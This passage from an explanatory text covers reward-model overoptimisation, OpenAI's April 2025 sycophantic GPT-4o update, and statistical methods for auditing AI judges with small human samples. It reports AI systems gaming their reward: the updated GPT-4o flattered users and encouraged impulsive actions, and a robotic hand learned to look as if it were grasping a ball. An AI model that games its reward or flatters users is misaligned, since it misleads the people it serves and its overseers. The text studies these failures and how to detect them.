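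The table lists the Arena results alongside each reward model's pairwise accuracy on difficult prompts, as reported in LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
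| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored below the untrained model. These differences are within the margin of error, so training with those reward models may have done no harm, but it had no measurable benefit. The best policy would beat the original Llama in about 55% of comparisons.

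Accuracy on human preferences predicted the results better than any other measure the researchers tried, with a correlation of about 0.7 in the table. However, they tried seven measures on each of seven categories of prompts and had only nine policies to compare. The highest of so many noisy correlations is probably an overestimate, which is another case of the optimizer's curse.

These results are consistent with the story-writing experiment. In the Arena study, the reward models judged only the original Llama's answers, not those of the trained policies, so accuracy on familiar answers should matter most. When judges have to keep comparing a changing policy's new answers, as in the later study, their accuracy on old ones is less informative. In line with this explanation, the Arena results correlated more strongly with reward models' accuracy in their weaker categories than with their average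 accuracy, perhaps because training exploits weak spots.

### Remedies in training

**Penalties for drift.** A KL penalty discourages all changes to the policy, whether they improve its answers or only its score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve it at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty can also be too strong. Among five weights that Raychev and colleagues tried, the weakest, 0.002, led to a peak reference rating of about 1,120, and the strongest, 0.1, to about 360.

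**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and use their average score, or the lowest one. In the example with normal errors, the best of 100 answers was worth 1.77. Averaging four reward models with independent errors raises this to 2.24. If all four share half of their error variance, it rises only to 1.97, and adding more models can't remove the shared error. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many mistakes, as the automated judges in an earlier section did. Aouad and colleagues cite research finding that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

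**Fresh labels.** Some developers collect new human comparisons during training. If they split the same total distance into *k* rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons in each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain in quality of

β × d × ln k.

Going from one round to four adds 1.39βd, and going from one to sixteen adds twice as much. This assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, which the researchers didn't test. New labels don't remove the optimizer's curse, since every new reward model has its own errors. They also can't correct raters' mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

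Labels have to come from outside the training loop to correct a judge's errors. In the story-writing experiment, the judges compared new stories at every step, but no human choices entered the training, so nothing corrected their errors.

**Importance weights.** Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons instead. They pause training, refit the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write, and continue. The weight of a pair of answers *a* and *b* is

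w = [π_now(a) × π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) × π_start(b)].

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write *a* and twice as likely to write *b*, the pair counts six times. This weighting can't help with kinds of answers that appear in none of the old pairs, and the reweighting described earlier for a new mix of cases has the same limit.

On a summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter policy with ordinary training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, according to a gold reward model. Refitting once raised this to 71.4%, and refitting twice to 73.6%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, about 3 to 4 points.

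Much of the improvement seems to come from another change. At each pause, the researchers also made the KL penalty measure distance from the current policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of single runs, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Because extreme weights make the results unstable, the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001 in their main experiments. A pair that has become a million times more likely then counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. The weights may therefore not be the main reason the method works in these tests.

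### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

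OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the clicks probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The click data was therefore one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separates their effects.

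The company had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that users liked but shouldn't have received.

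Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the figures were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block future launches over such problems, even when user trials look good.

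## Checking and correcting predictions with a small human sample

Comparing the proxy's scores with people's judgements of a random sample of the new answers is a more independent check than using users' clicks. The sample can be small because it is only used to estimate how far off the proxy is on average.

### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a new chatbot's answers users would accept. A reward model estimates the chance that users would accept each of 10,000 answers, and its estimates average 0.72. The developer draws 200 of these answers at random and has people mark each one as acceptable (1) or not (0). These labels average 0.08 lower than the reward model's estimates for the same 200 answers, so the corrected share is 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64.

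Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general formula:

corrected mean = average of f(X) over all new cases + average of Y − f(X) over the audit sample.

Survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator. It is unbiased however poor the proxy is. Since the audited cases are a random draw from the new cases, the proxy's expected average is the same in both groups, and the expected value of the corrected mean is

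E[f(X)] + E[Y] − E[f(X)] = E[Y].

If the reward model gave every answer a score of 1, the average gap would be larger, but the correction would still remove it.

The argument fails if the audit isn't random. Suppose the reward model is right on average for the 80% of answers that are short, but 0.40 too high for the other 20%, which are long research reports. The overall gap is −0.08. If reviewers skip the reports because they take an hour to read, the audit finds no gap and the estimate stays at 0.72. The developer also must not train the reward model on the audit labels, since it would then fit those 200 answers better than the other 9,800.

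The correction also makes the estimate more precise if human labels vary more than the gaps do. In the example, the labels have a standard deviation of 0.48 and the gaps one of 0.35. Because the reward model's average over 10,000 answers is almost exact, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the gaps, and the 200 labels do the work of

200 × (0.48 / 0.35)² ≈ 376.

The table assumes that the 200 labels themselves average 0.64 and that the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3.

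| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.72 | 0.714 to 0.726 |
| Human labels alone | 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Reward model with correction | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.69 |

The first interval is by far the narrowest, but it is around the wrong number. Scoring another million answers would make it narrower still.

### How much a proxy can save

A proxy can also make the estimate worse. If the reward model's scores varied as much as before but had nothing to do with what people accept, the gaps between scores and labels would vary more than the labels themselves, and 200 labels with the proxy would give only as much precision as 144 without it. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the proxy's contribution by a weight that shrinks towards zero when the proxy is uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited proxy scores, *n* labels give as much precision as n / (1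 − ρ²) labels without the proxy, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and human labels. For 200 labels, that is equivalent to 220 at a correlation of 0.3 and about 1,050 at 0.9.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from human labels alone, holds only in large samples, because the developer has to estimate the weight on the predictions from the same scarce labels. For normally distributed data with n human labels, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is 0.07 with 200 labels, which almost any useful proxy will exceed, but 0.20 with 27. The usual intervals also tend to be too narrow in small samples.

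Adding more proxies makes this problem worse, since each needs its own weight. *Surrogate-Powered Inference* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of regression that drops proxies which add little, so that additional proxies don't undo the benefit of earlier ones.

Developers of the strongest models face a stricter limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were smaller than the theory allows. The saving in the worked example, 200 labels instead of 376, is just below the limit.

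A proxy can do very little to reduce the number of human answers needed when it has little information about each case. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tried to make estimates of 37 opinions and 46 health outcomes from two American surveys more precise. They predicted people's answers from characteristics such as age, education, job and income, which a census survey records for more than three million people. Respondents to the opinion and health surveys served as the audit sample.

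| Predictor | Gain in effective sample size, health | Gain in effective sample size, opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier survey years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on the same year's survey | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

These figures are average gains for estimating means. The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so a 7.5% gain is like adding about 270 interviews. For the most predictable health outcomes, such as how people rate their own health, the gain was about 35%.

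Language models were more competitive with statistical models when the statistical models had little training data. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers. A statistical model reached 0.33 when trained on 100 answers, 0.46 on 1,000 and 0.49 on 5,000. A language model is therefore most useful for a new question that few people have answered. Wei and Zhu tested small or older language models, and current ones may predict better, but no model can predict an opinion from age, job and income if the opinion hardly depends on them. A reward model has an advantage because its input includes the answer that people would be judging.

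### Comparing systems

An audit of one system doesn't show how far off the proxy is for another. Suppose a second chatbot averages 0.70 on the reward model, below the first one's 0.72. If the developer assumes the same gap of −0.08 for both, the second chatbot's corrected share is 0.62, still below the first one's 0.64. But an audit of the second chatbot's own answers might find a gap of +0.01, perhaps because it writes plainly and the reward model gives higher scores to flourishes. Its corrected share would then be 0.71, which puts it ahead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes comparisons more fragile than single estimates.

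The same applies to the two groups in a drug trial. In an earlier example, a mapping equation predicted a utility gain of 0.06 from a knee drug whose side effects, unknown to the analyst, lowered utility by 0.08. If the investigators gave the EQ-5D to random patients in both groups, measured utility would on average be 0.08 below the prediction on the drug and match it on placebo. With 100 patients from each group, they would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting this difference. The ISPOR task force didn't ask every mapping study for a second dataset, but this check has to use patients who took the drug, so no outside dataset can replace it.

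Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn the idea into a procedure for comparing chatbots. They label a small share of one system's answers and use the labels to convert a cheap judge's scores into expected labels. They then label a few answers from each of the other systems to test whether the conversion still works.

The conversion is a rising step function, so a higher judge score never means a lower expected label. If equal numbers of answers had judge scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their average labels were 0.50, 0.44 and 0.60, the method would merge the first two groups and give both 0.47. One version also accounts for the answer's length, since judges often favour long answers.

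They tested the routine on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered each prompt:

- Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers supplied the labels for the conversion;
- the same model with a different random seed;
- the same model with different standing instructions;
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B;
- a system deliberately set up to give poor, confusing answers.

GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, scored every answer, and its scores were used in place of human labels. No person rated any answers, so the experiment shows that the statistics work when one model predicts another's scores, but not how well either model predicts people.

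The researchers repeated the analysis with different random samples and counted how often a 95% interval contained GPT-5's true average. They left the deliberately bad system out of this count.

| Method | Intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0% |
| Converted scores, treating the conversion as exact | 15% to 52% |
| Converted scores, allowing for uncertainty in the conversion | 70% to 89% |
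| The same, plus the average gap on labelled answers | about 95% |

The method in the last row, which also calculates uncertainty by repeated resampling, is close to prediction-powered inference with a converted proxy. The conversion can't be treated as exact, because it accounted for more than half of the total uncertainty when the researchers labelled only 5% of the answers (second row).

Calibration mattered much less for ranking. On average, raw scores ordered 91% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 94% for converted scores that accounted for length. A team that only wants to know which of several very different systems is best may not need calibration, but a team that wants to report a score does.

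The test for a new system checks whether the average gap between its labels and its converted scores is zero. This is a weaker condition than surrogacy and comparability, which concern every kind of answer, and it is the only one of the three that the team can check directly. Three of the four other systems passed. The deliberately bad one failed with a gap of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its converted scores were much too high. In a separate experiment on coding problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

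Landesberg and Narayan advise labelling 50 to 200 answers per system. That is plenty to detect a gap of −0.31, but not smaller ones. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.35, as in the worked example, a test with 50 labels would detect a true gap of 0.05 only about 17% of the time, and one with 200 labels about half the time. In many close comparisons between chatbots, the difference is about that size. Reporting an interval for the gap is therefore more informative than saying that a system passed.

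If a system fails, they recommend fitting a new conversion with labels from that system or refusing to report its score. Refusal seems too strict when the team has a random audit sample and wants only the average, since adding the gap to the converted mean gives an unbiased estimate. Refusal makes more sense if the team also plans to use the scores of individual answers, because correcting the average doesn't fix those.

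### How many answers to audit

A 95% interval has a margin of error of about 1.96 × SD / √*n*, where SD is the standard deviation of the gaps. Solving for *n* gives the size of the audit sample. The table uses the standard deviations from the worked example and assumes the developer has enough proxy scores to know their average almost exactly.

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With the proxy |
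|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 89 | 48 |
| ±0.05 | 355 | 189 |
| ±0.02 | 2,213 | 1,177 |

To get the same margin for the difference between two systems, the developer needs twice as many labels for each system. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, with or without a proxy.

The developer doesn't know the standard deviation of the gaps before the audit. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests borrowing the judge's correlation with people from an earlier study, or calculating the sample size for a range of plausible values. It recommends at least 30 human labels per condition. That is the minimum for the statistical methods to be reliable, but it doesn't ensure a precise estimate. In the example, 30 labels would give a margin of ±0.13.

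*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows that auditing more where the proxy is less reliable also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 for short answers and 0.5 for long reports, and reports make up 20% of answers. With 200 labels, auditing in proportion to frequency would cover 160 short answers and 40 reports. The best split is 123 and 77, because the share for each type should be proportional to its frequency times its standard deviation. The developer then averages the gap within each type and weights short answers by 0.8 and reports by 0.2. Compared with the proportional split, this reduces the standard error by 9%, about as much as 42 extra labels would.

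### Auditing as answers arrive

A developer who monitors a live chatbot can adjust the audit as labels come in. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which several cheap judges score every answer. For each answer, the method uses earlier audits to estimate how unpredictable the human label is for similar answers. It then decides at random whether to audit the answer, with a higher chance if the label is very unpredictable and never less than a fixed minimum.

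Because some answers are likelier to be audited than others, the developer has to weight the gaps. If an answer had a 10% chance, its gap counts ten times, and if it had a 50% chance, twice:

corrected mean = average over all answers of [proxy + (gap / chance of audit, if audited)].

An answer with a gap of −0.5 and a 10% chance of being selected for human labeling contributes a correction of −5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, which averages −0.5. This works only if the developer sets the chance before seeing the human label and records it.

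Continuous monitoring also tempts people to stop when they like the result. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if you look once, at a time fixed in advance. Suppose two systems are equally good and a team tests for a difference after every 100 labels, up to 500, stopping at the first significant result. The team will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

A betting game shows how an interval can remain valid every time the team checks it. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each new result at odds that would be fair if the true share were some possible value, say 0.64. If the true share is 0.64, the gambler's fortune does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. At any moment, the 95% interval contains all the possible values against which the gambler has not yet reached £20. Since the 1-in-20 limit covers every moment,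 the team can check as often as it wants and stop when the interval is narrow enough.

The drawback is a wider interval. In one simulation with 10,000 answers and an audit rate of about 20%, the method's final interval was 0.054 wide, compared with 0.034 for an interval calculated only once. The single calculation is the better choice for a team that knows its budget and can wait.

Gao and colleagues used 10,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with people (about 62% of the time). Their method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 0.10 wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. Most of the advantage probably comes from how the method combines judges and labels. In a simulation, choosing which answers to audit saved only about 10% of labels compared with auditing at random.

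Auditing the answers on which the judges disagreed did much worse than auditing answers at random. Judges can disagree about an answer that people find easy, and they can all agree and be wrong, as Mikhailov and colleagues found.

The guarantee assumes that the answers and people's judgements of them stay the same. A team that expects them to change should audit each period separately, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Weekly tests at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the gap never changed. Dividing the 5% by 52 keeps that chance to at most 5%, though only a larger gap will then raise the alarm.

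### What an audit misses

An audit of 200 random answers will usually miss a rare failure. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented reference, the audit has an 82% chance of missing them all. Finding no failures among 200 shows only that the rate is probably below about 1.5%, which still allows 150 among 10,000 answers. The developer would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Searching for such failures directly takes less work, for instance by checking every reference automatically. The developer can't include cases found this way in the average without knowing how likely each was to be picked.

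Errors that cancel out also don't show up in the average. If the reward model is 0.10 too high for beginners and 0.10 too low for experts, and the two groups are the same size, the average gap is zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing groups of users separately, or sorting answers into ten bands by predicted score and checking the gap in each. Each group needs its own labels, so spreading 200 labels evenly over ten bands leaves 20 per band and a margin of about ±0.15.

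A random audit can be unrepresentative if some people don't respond. If a developer invites 500 random users to judge the answers they received and 100 reply, the audit includes only people who reply to such invitations. Wei and Zhu note that prediction-powered inference doesn't correct for this bias. Paid raters respond almost every time, but the correction then moves the estimate towards their preferences instead of the users'.

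Finally, the human labels may be wrong, and systematic mistakes bias the estimate. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's programs contain a subtle bug and reviewers notice half of them. The audit will overstate the share of working programs by 10 percentage points, and more labels from the same reviewers will only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. Gao and colleagues assume error-free human labels, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), another study of partial audits, doesn't fully model label errors either. For code, the developer can check the labels by running tests or paying experts to spend longer on a few cases, but if nobody can judge an answer reliably, an audit measures only whether it looks right.

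### When there is no human sample

Sometimes there are no labels for the new cases and no way to get them in time. The analyst can then show how the result depends on errors that nobody has measured. Suppose a judge labels 72% of a chatbot's answers acceptable. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the relation

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate.

TPR is the share of truly acceptable answers that the judge labels acceptable, and FPR is the share of unacceptable ones that it labels acceptable by mistake. Rearranging gives the true rate for any assumed pair of values:

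| | FPR 30% | FPR 40% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 85% | 76% | 71% | 63% |
| TPR 90% | 70% | 64% | 55% |
| TPR 95% | 65% | 58% | 49% |

All nine results are compatible with the same 72%. If the developer wants to replace an old chatbot with a known rate of 60%, and is confident that the TPR is 90%, the new chatbot is better as long as the FPR is below 45%. The developer then only has to judge whether the FPR is that low, and evidence from similar answers may help.

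When a judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad, the formula greatly magnifies errors in the observed rate. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, an error of one point in the observed rate becomes five points in the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that, for such judges, the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the best alternatives, even when human labels were available to estimate the TPR and FPR. These rates may also differ between kinds of answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the rates in its estimation and allows for such differences.

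A health economist can do the same with a mapped utility. The treatment that costs £6,000 extra and raises predicted utility by 0.05 for four years has a cost per QALY of £30,000. That figure exceeds £35,000 if the true gain is below 0.043, so the decision changes if mapping overstates the gain by just over 0.007. Few mapping studies could rule out an error of that size, and a company that relies on one should say so.

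Correcting a suspected bias without human labels can make a judge less accurate. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) removed the effect of length from judges' scores. This helped on a dataset where people's preferences didn't depend on length, but on a set of summaries where people rated longer ones higher, it made the judge worse at picking the best summaries. The judge's scores alone can't show whether people's preferences depend on length.

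Landesberg and Narayan also refuse to report a score when many of a system's answers lie outside the range of judge scores that the labels cover. They still report a ranking in that case, but without labels a ranking can also be wrong if the judge overrates one system more than another.

An analyst can always present the result as a proxy, for instance by reporting the share of answers that the reward model labelled good without calling it the share that users would like.
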